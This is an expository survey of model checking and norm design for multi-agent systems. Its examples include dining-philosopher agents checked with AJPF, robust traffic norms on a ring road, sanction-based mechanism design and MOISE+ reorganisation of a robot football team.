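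A formal model can hide these limits. In the logic of Alechina and colleagues, a designer regiments a norm by attaching a special sanction that deletes every run containing a violation. The definition covers obligations with deadlines as well as prohibitions, so a designer could regiment the holder's deadline. The checker would then confirm that every holder gives what it has promised, because the runs with idle holders are no longer in the model, even though a holder in the actual institution could still accept a request and do nothing.

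## Three dining agents and the cost of not knowing their programs

Researchers checked the fish market and the resource institution without looking inside the agents, since anyone might have written them. Their proofs hold for every agent that could join, but few useful properties hold that widely. In *Model Checking Normative Agent Organisations*, Dennis, Tinnemeier and Meyer (2009) tested how much more a designer can prove when the checker also has access to the agents' programs. They placed three groups of agents under the same organisation, hid the programs of one group, and checked the same three properties for each group.

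### Chopsticks and deadlock

The example is the dining philosophers, an old problem in concurrent programming. Agents sit round a table with one chopstick between each pair of neighbours, and each agent needs the chopsticks on both its left and its right to eat. If every agent picks up its right chopstick and waits for the left one, nobody can ever eat, a situation called deadlock. The chopsticks stand for any resources that programs have to share.

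One known solution is a protocol in which odd-numbered agents pick up their right stick first and even-numbered agents their left. Agents 2 and 3 must then both start with the stick between them. The slower one waits with empty hands, so the agents can't all end up holding one stick each.

The organisation could regiment this order by giving a wrong pick-up no effect. Dennis and colleagues chose enforcement, to preserve the agents' autonomy, and wrote the organisation in ORWELL, a close relative of the language behind the train station example. ORWELL has three kinds of rule, which the organisation applies in a fixed order after each action. Suppose agent 1 picks up its left stick first:

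1. An effect rule updates the table. If the stick is lying there, agent 1 now holds it, and the organisation returns the answer "up" to the agent.
2. A counts-as rule classifies the new state. An odd-numbered agent that has food and holds its left stick without its right counts as a violator.
3. A sanction rule changes the table in response. Agent 1 loses its food and receives a mark as punished.

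Another counts-as rule picks out agents that have neither food nor sticks, and a sanction rule rewards them with food. The reward is meant to encourage agents to put their sticks down after a meal, but it also undoes the punishment. Agent 1 can put the stick down, get its food back and start again in the right order. But if its program holds on to sticks until it has eaten, it will never get the food back, and its neighbour will never get the stick.

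The fixed order of the rules can leave a violation unpunished. *On the Semantics and Verification of Normative Multi-Agent Systems* (Aştefănoaei, Dastani and colleagues, 2009) gives an example for a similar language. A driver goes through a red light, and the system takes the fine from the driver's bank account. The fine overdraws the account, which breaks a rule of the bank. But the system has already applied its counts-as rules for that step, so it doesn't punish the second violation. Repeating both sets of rules until nothing changes would solve this, but the repetition might never end.

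### Running the agents' own code

Dennis and colleagues used a checker called Agent Java PathFinder (AJPF), part of the MCAPL toolset. AJPF runs the agents' programs on a special version of the software that executes Java code, whereas SPIN explored a simplified model of each scene in the fish market. When more than one thing could happen next, such as when either of two agents could act, AJPF follows one option and later returns to try the others. It turns back when it reaches a state it has already visited.

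AJPF is built for belief-desire-intention (BDI) agents, whose programs consist of beliefs, goals and plans. A belief here is a fact the agent has stored. The checker can look it up, so a property can refer to it, as in "agent 1 believes it has eaten". Dennis and colleagues ran the ORWELL organisation as though it were one more agent, with the facts about the table as its beliefs. They did not prove that their version of ORWELL matches the language's original definition.

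This method is slow. *Model checking agent programming languages* (Dennis, Fisher and colleagues, 2011) compared checkers on a program for two robots that collect and burn rubbish. SPIN, working on a translation of the program, explored 333,413 states in 65 seconds. AJPF took nine hours to explore only 23,655, because each step runs a lot of Java code. The paper's other examples also ran into state explosion as agents were added.

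Engineers still accept this drawback because the result applies to the program itself. *Safe-ROS* (2025) uses AJPF to check an agent responsible for a robot's safety, and *An Abstract Architecture for Explainable Autonomy in Hazardous Environments* (2026) recommends AJPF because it checks the code the agent will run in operation. ORWELL has not lasted as well and is not among the languages listed in the MCAPL Project's *mcapl/mcapl* repository.

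### Three groups of agents

The three agents in System A follow the protocol. Each aims to eat, keeps its sticks until it has eaten, and then puts them down. The three agents in System B are identical and all pick up their right stick first, which violates the protocol when agent 2 does it. The agents in System C choose almost at random among the five possible actions: picking up either stick, putting down either stick, and eating. Their programs are hidden from the checker as far as possible.

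Dennis and colleagues checked three properties on each system:

1. Whenever all the agents hold their right sticks, or all hold their left sticks, at least one of them believes it has eaten. That agent is about to put a stick down, so there is no deadlock.
2. A punished agent never has food again.
3. After an agent breaks the protocol, it either never has food again or eventually receives a reward.

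| Property | System A (follows the protocol) | System B (identical agents) | System C (near-random, hidden) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. No deadlock | true: 40 min, 8,214 states | false: 2 min, 432 states | false: 16 s, 46 states |
| 2. No food after punishment | true: 40 min, 8,214 states | true: 30 min, 5,622 states | false: 11 s, 57 states |
| 3. No food, or a reward | true: 1 h 7 min, 9,878 states | true: 1 h 2 min, 10,352 states | true: 15 h, 256,049 states |

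In the first row, as expected, the protocol prevents deadlock in System A, while in System B all three agents can pick up their right sticks and wait.

The second property holds trivially in System A if, as Dennis and colleagues expected, no agent is ever punished. In System B it depends on the agents' habits. Agent 2 loses its food when it picks up the wrong stick. It then can't eat, so it never puts its sticks down and never earns a reward. The random agents of System C sometimes put their sticks down after a punishment, and the organisation then gives them food. Systems B and C have the same rules, so a checker that could not distinguish their agents would have to report the property as false.

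In System B, agent 2 never releases a stick that agent 1 needs, so agent 1 goes hungry unless it has already eaten. A property can still be "true" in this system, because none of the three tests whether every agent gets a meal.

### Twenty-six times as many states

AJPF needed only seconds for System C in the first two rows, but these times are not comparable with the others, so they don't show that hidden agents are quick to check. A checker can stop at the first run that breaks the property. The 16 seconds is therefore how long AJPF took to find such a run, whereas a "true" result requires the full search.

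Only the third property is true in all three systems, so only that row allows a fair comparison. The compliant agents produced 9,878 states and took 1 hour 7 minutes. The hidden agents produced 256,049 states, 26 times as many, and took 15 hours, about 13 times as long.

The difference comes from the number of options at each turn. A compliant agent's program largely determines its next action, so most of the variation is in the order in which the agents act. When the program is hidden, the checker has to allow for many more actions, including pointless ones such as reaching for a stick that another agent is holding. Dennis and colleagues attribute the larger search to these "illogical" states. Hiding the program enlarges the search only because the checker must allow for these extra actions, so an agent that acted at random would require just as large a search even if its code were public.

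The experiment probably understates how long it takes to check a system when the agents' programs are unknown. To save time, Dennis and colleagues used three agents instead of the five they originally planned. They also limited each random agent to five actions per run, and did not let it put a stick down before trying to pick one up, or eat before trying to pick up both. A complete meal takes exactly five actions, so System C contains no run in which an agent finishes one meal and starts another. The 15-hour result therefore doesn't cover unknown agents that keep acting after five actions, which a real open system would have to handle.

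The printed formula for the third property treats holding only the left stick as the violation. That is correct for agents 1 and 3, but agent 2 is supposed to pick up the left stick first, so the row is poor evidence about agent 2. This is also a toy problem, with one table, three agents and five actions. The ratio of 26 shows that hidden programs can make verification much harder, but there is no reason to expect the same ratio elsewhere.

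### The bug that obedient agents exposed

The more useful result came from a mistake in the first version of the organisation. An agent that reached for a stick in its neighbour's hand received no answer, so the value that should have been "up" or "down" stayed blank. On some runs the agent then carried on as though it had the stick and reached for the other one, which broke the protocol. Its program was written to obey the rules, but the organisation had not given it enough information to do so. Dennis and colleagues fixed this by returning "down" when a stick is not available.

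The random agents would have been little help in finding this bug, because a violation needs explaining only when the agents are supposed to comply. Random agents break the protocol anyway, so a property such as "nobody commits a violation" fails for them with or without the missing answer.

Viganò and Colombetti also looked for faults in the rules by assuming compliance, but they considered only runs without violations. That method would have missed this bug, because it excludes the runs that reveal it, which contain a violation. To find a program that tries to comply and fails, a checker has to run the program, not just select runs on which everyone happens to comply.

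Dennis and colleagues also suggest that the designer of an open system could publish an agent already verified as compliant, as a guide for outside developers. An agent based on it would still need its own check, because the proof covers only the program that AJPF ran, and only alongside the agents it ran with.

### One known agent among strangers

Designers often know their own agent's program but not the other agents' programs. *The MCAPL Framework Manual 2024* (Dennis, 2024) explains how to check such an agent by replacing its surroundings with random inputs. At the dining table, this would mean keeping agent 1's program, removing the other agents, and randomly answering "up" or "down" each time agent 1 tries to pick up a stick.

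Many simple properties then fail. "Agent 1 eventually eats" is false, because the answer might be "down" every time. Dennis found the same with a car's cruise control, and recommends conditional properties instead. A suitable one for agent 1 would be "if it eventually gets each stick it reaches for, and its food is still there, then it eventually eats". This can be proved from agent 1's program alone, however the neighbours behave. But it does not show that the neighbours will ever put their sticks down, so the designer has to ensure that in some other way, perhaps through the organisation's rules.

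Random inputs add states too, so by default the MCAPL tools change them only after the agent has acted. Dennis considers this fairly safe if the agent reasons much faster than its surroundings change. Stronger assumptions shrink the search further but increase the risk of leaving out something that happens in practice.

### Agents with a copy of the organisation

The compliant diners follow the protocol because a programmer wrote the order of the sticks into their plans. They have no record of the rule, so if the organisation reversed the order, someone would have to rewrite their plans. Jensen (2015), in *Model Checking AORTA*, checked agents that can read the rules. AORTA is a component that a programmer attaches to a BDI agent, and it stores a description of the organisation, including its roles, the objectives of each role, the dependencies between roles, and obligations with deadlines.

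On each cycle, AORTA works out which obligations have started, been met or been missed. It then lists the agent's options, such as taking on a role, working on an obligation, delegating a task or informing a colleague. Finally, the agent's own rules select at most one option to act on. The programmer can therefore write a rule like "if I have an obligation, commit to it" without naming any particular obligation.

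Jensen's example has two agents writing a scientific paper. Alice becomes the editor and produces a first draft with a title, an abstract and section headings. Bob becomes a writer and adds the sections and references, and Alice writes the conclusion. Bob can't start until the draft exists, and Alice needs Bob's sections for the final version. Jensen extended AJPF so that a property can refer to what an agent believes about the organisation as well as to its other beliefs. These are five of the twelve properties he checked:

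| Property | Result | States explored | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alice eventually becomes editor | true | 6 | 14 s |
| Alice eventually becomes a writer | false | 11 | 40 s |
| Alice eventually learns that Bob is a writer | true | 21 | 1 min 38 s |
| Alice eventually believes the paper is finished | true | 167 | 8 min 34 s |
| Every obligation is eventually fulfilled | true | 251 | 10 min 33 s |

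The example has only 251 states, so AJPF spent more than two seconds on each. Jensen measured that an AORTA cycle ran about ten times slower inside the checker than outside it, partly because he attached the existing AORTA software unchanged instead of rebuilding it from the parts that AJPF handles efficiently. The benefit is that the results apply to the software that agents actually use. Dennis and colleagues made the opposite choice with ORWELL.

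*Model Checking of vGOAL* (2024) criticises the MCAPL tools for exploring the whole state space again for each property. Some of that time can be saved by building the state space once and testing all the properties on it. When Jensen tried this, the build took about ten minutes, and each property in the table then took less than three seconds.

The guarantees are narrower than the wording of the properties suggests. In this example, Alice "writes" the abstract by storing the belief that it is written, so the check covers how the work is coordinated but not the writing itself. Both agents also commit to every obligation they have. Jensen, Aldewereld and Dignum, in *Dimensions of Organizational Coordination*, call such systems "restricted", because the designer admits only agents that want to achieve the organisation's objectives and are able to. In a "regulated" system, agents may have other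 desires and neglect their duties. AORTA can record such violations, but none occur in the example with Alice and Bob.

The model also has no separate organisation, only the copy that each agent carries. The checker can confirm that Alice's copy comes to include Bob's role, but if two agents' copies disagreed, there would be no official record to compare them with. ORWELL has such a record, because its organisation keeps its own list of who holds which stick.

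## Traffic rules that only some agents obey

The dining agents came in uniform groups, but traffic is usually a mix of many drivers who give way where they should and a few who do not. The designer therefore needs to know how many drivers can break the rules before the rules stop working. *The Simple Normative Systems Language*, by Ågotnes, van der Hoek and colleagues, describes a road small enough to work this out by hand.

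### A ring road with two lanes

The road is a two-lane ring divided into positions that should each hold one vehicle. At each step, all the vehicles act at once. A car or taxi can stand still or move forward one position, either straight on or into the other lane, while an ambulance can move forward up to two. A vehicle can only enter a position that is empty when it sets off.

Three norms apply. Ambulances have priority over other vehicles, and private cars must keep out of the right lane. Under the third, the give-way norm, when two vehicles are side by side, the one on the left must stand still for that step to let the other go first.

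The model is a graph in which each state records where every vehicle is and each transition is one joint step by all of them. A norm system is a set of forbidden transitions. The designer may choose any set that leaves at least one legal transition out of every state. If every vehicle obeys, the designer can delete the forbidden transitions and check whether the remaining graph meets the goal.

Take two taxis side by side. Each has three options, which gives nine joint steps:

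| | Right taxi stands | Right taxi goes straight | Right taxi moves left |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Left taxi stands** | safe | safe | safe |
| **Left taxi goes straight** | safe | safe | crash |
| **Left taxi moves right** | safe | crash | safe |

The give-way norm deletes the lower two rows, which contain both crashes. Taxis that are not side by side cannot collide, because each moves at most one position and only into an empty one. With full compliance, AG ¬crash therefore holds, meaning that no two taxis are ever in the same position on any run.

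The guarantee fails if either taxi disobeys. If the left taxi disobeys, the lower rows become possible again, and two of the nine joint steps are crashes. If only the right taxi disobeys, the first step is safe, because the norm does not restrict a taxi in the right lane. But the disobedient taxi can move into the left lane, one position ahead of the other. If the obedient taxi then draws level on the right, the disobedient taxi has to give way, and they crash if it drives straight on while the other moves left.

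The three norms, as printed, do not always prevent crashes when there is one ambulance, although Ågotnes and colleagues also state that they do. The priority norm stops a vehicle only if the ambulance is directly behind it in the same lane. For example, an ambulance could be at position 1 in the right lane and a car at position 2 in the left lane, with no other vehicles nearby. The ambulance may go straight and then left, the car may go straight, and both arrive at position 3 in the left lane. No norm forbids either move, so a crash is possible even when everyone obeys.

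### Which agents have to comply

*Robust normative systems and a logic of norm compliance* (Ågotnes, van der Hoek and Wooldridge, 2009) defines how a goal can depend on which agents comply with the norms. If only the agents in a group C comply, the designer deletes only the forbidden transitions that belong to members of C. The group is sufficient for a goal if the goal holds whenever all of C complies, whether or not the other agents do. It is necessary if the goal holds only when all of C complies. The resilience of a norm system is the largest number of agents that can defect, whichever ones they are, without the goal failing. For the two taxis, the only sufficient group contains both, so the resilience is 0.

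The paper's example is a computer room with one printer, two scanners and three PCs. Agent a needs the printer and a PC, b needs the printer and a scanner, c needs a scanner and a PC, and d needs only a scanner. The agents take turns. Under the norm being tested, an agent that has everything it needs must release it all on its next turn. The goal is that every agent repeatedly gets what it needs.

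Both a and b must comply, because either could keep the only printer for ever. That is not enough, since c and d could then keep both scanners and leave b without one. If either c or d joins a and b, the goal holds. Ågotnes and colleagues then vary the case:

| Situation | Smallest sufficient groups | Resilience |
|---|---|---|
| Four agents with different needs | a, b and c; or a, b and d | 0 |
| Agent a has left | any two of b, c and d | 1 |
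| All four agents need only a PC | any two | 2 |

The resilience in the first row is 0, even though the room can tolerate a defection by d, because resilience is a worst-case figure. A designer who knows which agents are reliable can often guarantee more. Some conditions cannot be expressed as a number or a list. For example, a plant might avoid overheating as long as at least one sensor works and either a relief valve or the automatic shutdown works. Ågotnes and colleagues provide a logic in which a designer can write such conditions and have a model checker test them.

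A norm system can be robust to defections only if it restricts agents' freedom more than would be necessary if everyone obeyed. A norm system is minimal if it forbids nothing beyond what the goal requires. Every agent that a minimal system restricts must comply for the goal to be met, because if one of them could defect harmlessly, the restrictions on that agent would be unnecessary. In the last row of the table, the norm binds four agents although the compliance of any two would be enough.

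More compliance can also make a desirable property false. Suppose the right taxi breaks down for good while the left taxi is beside it. An obedient left taxi must then stand still for ever, so the property "the left taxi can still drive on" is true only if it disobeys. Requiring every state to keep a legal transition does not prevent this, because standing still is legal. Ågotnes and colleagues call their give-way norm "rather conservative" and note that a less restrictive version would need signals between vehicles.

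### The cost of checking and of finding norms

The breakdown can make it hard to check whether a group is sufficient. For a goal about all runs, such as AG ¬crash, the designer needs only one check, which assumes that only the group complies. Further compliance can only remove runs, so it cannot introduce a crash. For a goal that requires some run to exist, further compliance might remove the run that was needed, so the designer may have to check every larger group as well. With twenty agents, there are 1,048,576 possible groups.

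Ågotnes and colleagues prove how hard these problems are in general:

| Question | Complexity |
|---|---|
| Is this group sufficient for a goal about all runs? | polynomial time |
| Is this group sufficient for any goal in the logic? | co-NP-complete |
| Is this group necessary? | co-NP-complete |
| Is every group of at least k agents sufficient? | co-NP-complete |
| Is there a norm system for which this group is sufficient? | Σ₂ᵖ-complete |

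Polynomial time means that the work grows no faster than some fixed power of the input's size. For a co-NP problem, a "no" answer has a short proof that a computer can check quickly. Here the proof is a single group of agents whose compliance does not secure the goal. A "yes" answer may have no such proof, and every known method takes exponential time on the worst cases. Finding a norm system is a level harder, because each candidate has to pass a check that is co-NP-complete.

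In practice, a designer with a safety goal and a list of trusted agents can check a given norm system about as easily as any other model. Working out how many agents may defect, without specifying which ones, takes more computation. Even for a safety goal, the obvious method is to check every group of the chosen size, and there are 184,756 ways to choose ten agents out of twenty.

All these results measure the input by the size of the graph, which is subject to state explosion. Five vehicles on a ring with ten positions in each lane have 3.2 million possible arrangements. Engineers write programs instead of drawing such graphs, and the complexity changes when the program is the input. Checking whether one norm system is less restrictive than another takes polynomial time on an explicit graph, but Ågotnes and colleagues prove that it is PSPACE-complete when the vehicles are described as programs.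 This means that it needs only a moderate amount of memory, but all known methods can take exponential time.

### Ranking violations by severity

Counting defectors treats a car in the priority lane like a taxi that causes a crash. Gasparini, Norman and colleagues, in *Severity-Sensitive Robustness Analysis in Normative Systems*, let the designer state which violations are worse. Their example has a drone, a helicopter and a patrol boat guarding a restricted area of sea, which an unauthorised boat has entered. There are five norms:

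1. The drone must monitor the area.
2. If the drone does not, the helicopter must.
3. One of the three must intercept the boat.
4. If none of them does, one must report it.
5. The drone must not reveal its location.

Norms 2 and 4 apply only after another norm has been violated, and they limit the damage. In one situation, the drone monitors the area and someone reports the boat, but nobody intercepts it, which breaks norm 3. In another, the drone intercepts the boat and gives away its location while the helicopter monitors, which breaks norms 1 and 5. If all violations count equally, the first situation is better because it contains one violation instead of two.

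The designer, however, considers breaches of norms 3 and 4 the most severe, then norm 2, then norms 1 and 5. An algorithm combines this order with the norms and ranks all situations from 1, where the agents comply fully, to 15, where they break all five norms. The interception now has rank 3 and the mere report has rank 6. A model checker can then test whether the team can finish its job without entering a situation of rank 6 or worse.

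The designer need not rank every pair of norms. Gasparini and colleagues prefer such a partial ordering to measuring severity by the size of the penalty. If robbery typically brings six months in prison and murder 25 years, adding up penalties would make fifty robberies equivalent to a murder. They acknowledge that their method compares norms one at a time, although some violations are much worse in combination. If one norm bans stopping in the left lane and another bans stopping in the right, breaking either is a nuisance, but breaking both at once blocks the road.

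### Agents that choose whether to comply

So far we have fixed in advance which agents break the rules. A norm-aware driver, however, decides whether to comply, and may consider what other drivers will do. *Normative System Games* (Ågotnes, van der Hoek and Wooldridge, 2007) models this decision as a game. In the paper's example, two agents want the same resource, and whichever has it can keep it or hand it over. The proposed norm forbids keeping it, so that the resource passes back and forth between them.

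Each agent has a list of goals in order of preference, from "it is possible that I get the resource" up to "I always have it". An agent's benefit from the norm is the number of places it rises on its list. If both agents comply, each rises two places. If only one complies, the other rises three and the compliant agent gains nothing. If neither complies, neither gains. Defecting is never worse for an agent and is better when the other complies, so mutual compliance is not stable, even though it would benefit both. Deciding whether some norm system makes compliance stable is NP-complete, so a suitable system is easy to verify but may be hard to find.

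Sanctions can change what is worth doing for an agent. In *Verifying Normative Behaviour via Normative Mechanism Design*, Bulling and Dastani give the designer two kinds of rule, as in the train station program. One classifies parking without paying as a violation, and the other imposes a fine of 50 euros for it. Each agent has a list of temporal formulas, each with a value, and a run is worth the value of the first formula on the list that the run satisfies.

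One driver most wants to park without paying or being fined (3), then to avoid a fine (2), and then just to park (1). Another has an employer who pays fines but not parking fees, and cares only about parking without paying (2) or, failing that, parking at all (1).

| | Pays, no fine in force | Does not pay, no fine in force | Pays, fine in force | Does not pay, fine in force |
|---|---|---|---|---|
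| **Driver who minds fines** | 2 | 3 | 2 | 1 |
| **Driver with the employer** | 1 | 2 | 1 | 2 |

The fine makes paying the better choice for the first driver but has no effect on the second, so whether the rules work depends on who is driving.

In the verification problem, the designer lists the combinations of preferences the agents might have and states which runs are acceptable for each. The norms and sanctions pass if, for every combination on the list, every Nash equilibrium produces an acceptable run. A Nash equilibrium is a choice of strategies, one per agent, from which no agent can gain by switching alone. If the list includes the driver with the employer, and the designer wants everyone who parks to pay, the fine fails the test.

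Bulling and Dastani prove this problem Π₂ᵖ-complete. For every combination of strategies, the designer has to establish either that the run is acceptable or that some agent would gain by switching. This puts a search for a profitable switch inside a search through all combinations. Deciding whether any suitable set of norms and sanctions exists adds another layer of search and is Σ₃ᵖ-complete. *Norm-based mechanism design* (Bulling and Dastani, 2016), a longer treatment, gives the same two complexity results and notes that they match those of related problems. *Enforcing Equilibria in Multi-Agent Systems* studies norms for games written as programs, which require far more computation. Making sure that at least one equilibrium has the desired behaviour is 2EXPTIME-complete, so the time can grow as an exponential of an exponential. The method for ruling out every bad equilibrium may add a third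 exponential.

Bulling and Dastani's test checks that every equilibrium is acceptable, so a game with no equilibrium in the fixed strategies they consider passes automatically. This happens, for example, when one player wants two coins to match and the other wants them to differ, because one of them always gains by switching. A designer then learns nothing from the pass about what the players will do. Viganò and Colombetti closed a similar loophole by requiring at least one compliant run, and a designer could likewise require at least one equilibrium.

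The sanctions in this framework can also be stronger than fines, because they can remove choices. In Bulling and Dastani's example, two agents each show heads or tails, and under one set of preferences both gain if their choices differ. The designer wants to avoid the state that differing choices produce. The sanction changes the facts in that state so that the agents can no longer make differing choices. Bulling and Dastani concede that their norms can steer agents in almost arbitrary ways, and suggest limiting the facts that a sanction may change.

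### Adding norms with deadlines

Alechina and colleagues separate norms from what vehicles can physically do, partly because designers change norms more often. In their normative update, the designer takes an existing model, adds a set of norms and checks what the agents can still achieve. Each norm has a condition that brings it into force, something it forbids or requires, a deadline at which it lapses or falls due, and a sanction.

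Dell'Anna, Alechina and colleagues (2022) give a norm of this form in *The Complexity of Norm Synthesis and Revision*. In their example, heavy lorries sometimes crash at the bottom of a steep street with a blind corner. The norm comes into force when a lorry is on the street, forbids the lorry to exceed 15 mph, and lapses when the lorry leaves.

To see what the update computes, suppose the street has three blocks. A lorry takes two steps to drive a block slowly and one step to drive it fast, and it gets one fine for each block it drives fast. The depot at the bottom closes after four steps.

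| Blocks driven fast | Steps taken | Fines | In time for the depot? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 6 | 0 | no |
| 1 | 5 | 1 | no |
| 2 | 4 | 2 | yes |
| 3 | 3 | 3 | yes |

Alechina and colleagues attach a limit on sanctions to temporal operators, so E^≤1 F depot means that some run reaches the depot in time with at most one fine. This formula is false, but E^≤2 F depot is true. The designer learns that delivery in time is possible under the norm but incurs at least two fines. If the designer regimented the speed limit instead, all runs with a fast block would disappear, and no lorry could arrive in time.

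Deadlines make this harder than marking transitions as forbidden. Suppose the norm came into force only at a warning sign at the top of the street. Two lorries could then be at the same point and speed, but only one would be in violation if the other had joined from a side road below the sign. The current state is not enough to tell them apart, so the checker also has to take into account how each lorry got there.

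For a single agent, the problem is PSPACE-complete. Alechina and colleagues mention an algorithm whose running time is exponential in the limit on sanctions but polynomial in the number of states and transitions, which suits a large model with a small limit. They also extend the logic to groups, so a designer can check whether some agents have a joint strategy that reaches a goal within a given number of sanctions, whatever the others do. This problem can also be solved in PSPACE, so adding agents does not move it to a harder complexity class.

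Verification generally takes more computation when norms are more expressive, as Alechina, Dastani and Logan observe in their survey for *Normative Multi-Agent Systems* (Villata, 2018). This gives designers a practical reason to state a rule as a simple ban on certain moves when they can.

### A known model, perfect detection and known preferences

Every result above is about a known, finite model. In the ring road model, vehicles move in whole steps and two taxis can swap lanes diagonally without touching, so a proof that the norms prevent crashes does not cover collisions during such swaps.

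A designer who has no model of a system may still have records of its runs. Dell'Anna and colleagues study how to find a norm from such records when each run is labelled good or bad. The norm has to concern something a driver directly controls, such as speed. It cannot simply be "do not collide", because one driver does not directly control whether a collision happens. Finding a norm that every bad run violates and every good run obeys is NP-complete, as is finding the smallest change to an existing norm that achieves this. For some records no such norm exists, and when one does, it is only guaranteed to fit the recorded runs, not all the runs that could occur.

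Like the resource institution, the models with sanctions also assume perfect detection. If a camera on the steep street misses some lorries, a driver might speed through two blocks and receive no fine. The claim that no lorry reaches the depot in time with fewer than two fines is then false, even though the norm and the fine haven't changed. A probability would be more useful here. Gasparini and colleagues point out that their model checker, PRISM, can calculate how likely an undesirable situation is if someone supplies the probability of each violation.

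To set incentives, the designer has to know what the agents want, which is hard in an open system. Testing the norms against more possible preferences makes a pass more informative, but one set of norms then has to work for all of them. Bulling and Dastani suggest modelling agents that no sanction can influence with preferences that mention none of the facts a norm can change. The test also assumes that the agents reach an equilibrium, but a driver who minds fines and hasn't seen the sign may park without paying, even though paying would have suited them better.

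## A robot football team that changes its own organisation

In the traffic examples, the rules could change, but agents such as taxis kept their roles. A football team may also need to change its roles during a match, for example by turning a midfielder into a defender to protect a lead. What the designer proved about the old formation may then not hold for the new one.

Hübner, Sichman and Boissier (2002) use a football team to illustrate MOISE+, a language for describing organisations that they present in *A Model for the Structural, Functional, and Deontic Specification of Organizations*. They kept its parts largely independent so that a designer or the agents themselves can change one without rewriting the others.

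### Roles, missions and obligations

The structural part lists the roles, which include coach, leader, goalkeeper, back, midfielder and attacker. Links determine which roles may know about, communicate with or give orders to which others. The coach and the leader both have authority over every player. An agent may hold two roles only if the specification declares them compatible, as it does for leader and back.

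Roles belong to groups, here a defence and an attack, and the specification sets how many agents may play each role. The team is well formed if it has one well-formed defence, one well-formed attack, one leader and one or two coaches.

The functional part describes how the team scores. The ball must reach midfield, then the attacking area, and then a player must kick it at the opponents' goal. Each of these steps divides into smaller goals, which the players pursue in sequence, in parallel or as alternatives. The designer groups the goals into missions. An agent that commits to mission m2, for instance, agrees to get the ball as left midfielder and then pass it to the left attacker.

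Obligations and permissions tie missions to roles. Midfielders must commit to m2 and m3, and attackers to m4 and m5, while the goalkeeper may decide when to start the whole attack. If the team adopts a new way of attacking, the missions, obligations and permissions have to change, but the roles can stay the same.

### Who may change the team

In Briot's example of a team that becomes more defensive, the coach orders the change. A player can also start a change, as in a one-two, a brief exchange in which the player passes to a teammate and runs forward for the return pass.

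The MOISE+ team follows the first pattern but divides the coach's job among several agents. *Using the MOISE+ for a Cooperative Framework of MAS Reorganisation* (Hübner, Sichman and Boissier, 2004) describes the reorganisation process in MOISE+ itself, as a group with its own roles and missions, so any agent that can read the team's organisation can also read how to take part in changing it.

| Phase | Agent | Power or duty |
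|---|---|---|
| Monitoring | Monitor | Decides that the team needs to reorganise and reports the problem |
| Design | Organisation manager | Invites designers |
| Design | Outside experts | Must propose a plan of changes |
| Design | Members of the team | May propose a plan of changes |
| Selection | Selector | Chooses one plan |
| Implementation | Organisation manager | Carries out the chosen plan |

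Another agent, the historian, records every change. The manager has authority over all the agents and alters the organisation, but it depends on the monitor to report a need for change and on the selector to pick a plan. A plan may cover the whole specification, including the reorganisation group, so a careless plan could abolish the selector and leave the team unable to reorganise again.

Monitoring is hard because a team can lose for reasons that no reorganisation would fix. Hübner and colleagues describe the possibilities with four sets of behaviours: those the environment allows (E), those the structure allows (S), those the team's plans cover (F), and those that achieve its purpose (P). A well-organised team must at least satisfy:

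E ∩ S ∩ F ∩ P ≠ ∅

This means that at least one behaviour belongs to all four sets. If the opponents are so fast that the robots cannot win whatever they do, E and P have no behaviour in common, and a new formation won't help. Reorganising can help if a winning move exists but the structure forbids it, or if the structure permits it but no plan includes it. Like the exit test at the fish market, the condition shows only that a good outcome is possible.

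### Two thousand matches

Hübner and colleagues tried the process in TeamBots, a football simulator, on a team with five playing roles, one monitor, nine designers and one selector. The monitor called for a reorganisation every 24,000 steps, or five times in a 120,000-step match, without checking for problems. Each designer had one standard proposal, such as enlarging the players' areas or switching to one back, one midfielder and three attackers. The selector could accept one of the nine proposals or leave the team unchanged.

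The selector learned from experience which choice to make, using a method called Q-learning. It stored a value Q(s, a) for each choice a in each situation s, where a situation consisted of the score and which of the five reorganisations was due. The reward r for a choice was the number of goals the team scored after it, minus the number it conceded. The selector then updated the stored value:

Q(s, a) ← Q(s, a) + α (r + γ max Q(s′, a′) − Q(s, a))

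The update moves the value a fraction α of the way towards the reward plus γ = 0.9 times the best value available in the next situation, s′.

The selector learned a good policy after about 480 of the 2,000 matches, all played against the same opponent. Hübner and colleagues plot the final scores but give no win rate, and they do not compare the team with one that keeps the same formation. The experiment therefore shows that the four phases work together, but not how much the team gained from reorganising. To experiment with different options, the selector made 50% of its choices at random in the first match. This share fell by 0.01 percentage points per match, so about 30% of its choices were still random in the last one.

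The fixed list of proposals would make this team fairly easy to check. Ten options at each of five reorganisations give 100,000 sequences per match. If each proposal depends only on the current organisation, then before kick-off a computer could check every formation the team might reach, whatever the selector later learns. This is no longer possible once players can make their own proposals, as the general model allows.

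### When players start the change

In *Applying an Agent-Oriented Methodology to the Design of Artificial Organizations*, Drogoul and Collinot (1998) built a team without a coach. Each robot can shoot, take up a position for a pass, block an opponent or defend. A robot's role is whichever of these it is doing.

A robot that becomes the shooter asks its teammates how well they could help and offers contracts to those best placed. If a teammate has a better chance of shooting, the shooter gives that teammate a contract for the shot and cancels all its own earlier contracts. The new shooter then forms its own group. Two such handovers in quick succession make a one-two pass.

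A robot accepts the first offer it gets, however poor, and refuses all others until its group releases it. In matches between real robots, a robot defends if it is not the shooter and has no contract. This default guarantees that every robot always has a role, but nobody can predict which groups will form.

The team competed in 1996 and 1997, winning several games but no tournament. Drogoul and Collinot attribute the defeats to weak basic skills, such as anticipating the ball's movement. They do not measure what the self-formed groups contributed.

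Picard, Hübner and colleagues, in *Reorganisation and Self-organisation in Multi-Agent Systems*, place the two approaches at opposite ends of a scale from full checkability to full adaptation. Agents that organise themselves may never stop changing. Picard and colleagues suggest combining the two approaches, with a specification that sets limits the self-organising agents cannot break.

How often a team has to reorganise also depends on how detailed its specification is. Penserini, Dignum and colleagues give an example from Dutch emergency planning in *Balancing Organizational Regulation and Agent Autonomy*. A detailed model might require a driver, a nurse and a first-aid specialist to evacuate casualties by ambulance. A looser one assigns evacuation to "crisis solvers", so a bystander with a car can help if no medics are around. The detailed approach needs separate models for a local incident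 and a larger emergency, while the looser model covers both unchanged. But the looser model gives agents less guidance on doing the job efficiently.

### Checks before a change

Before the manager carries out a plan, it can check the organisation that would result. The simplest check is whether the new structure is well formed, which mostly means counting groups and role-holders.

The manager can also check whether the available agents can fill every role. Suppose a team has five robots and five roles that each need exactly one player, and no two roles are compatible, so no robot can play more than one. If one robot breaks down, the remaining four cannot form a valid team however they swap roles. The manager has to change the specification by removing a role or declaring two roles compatible.

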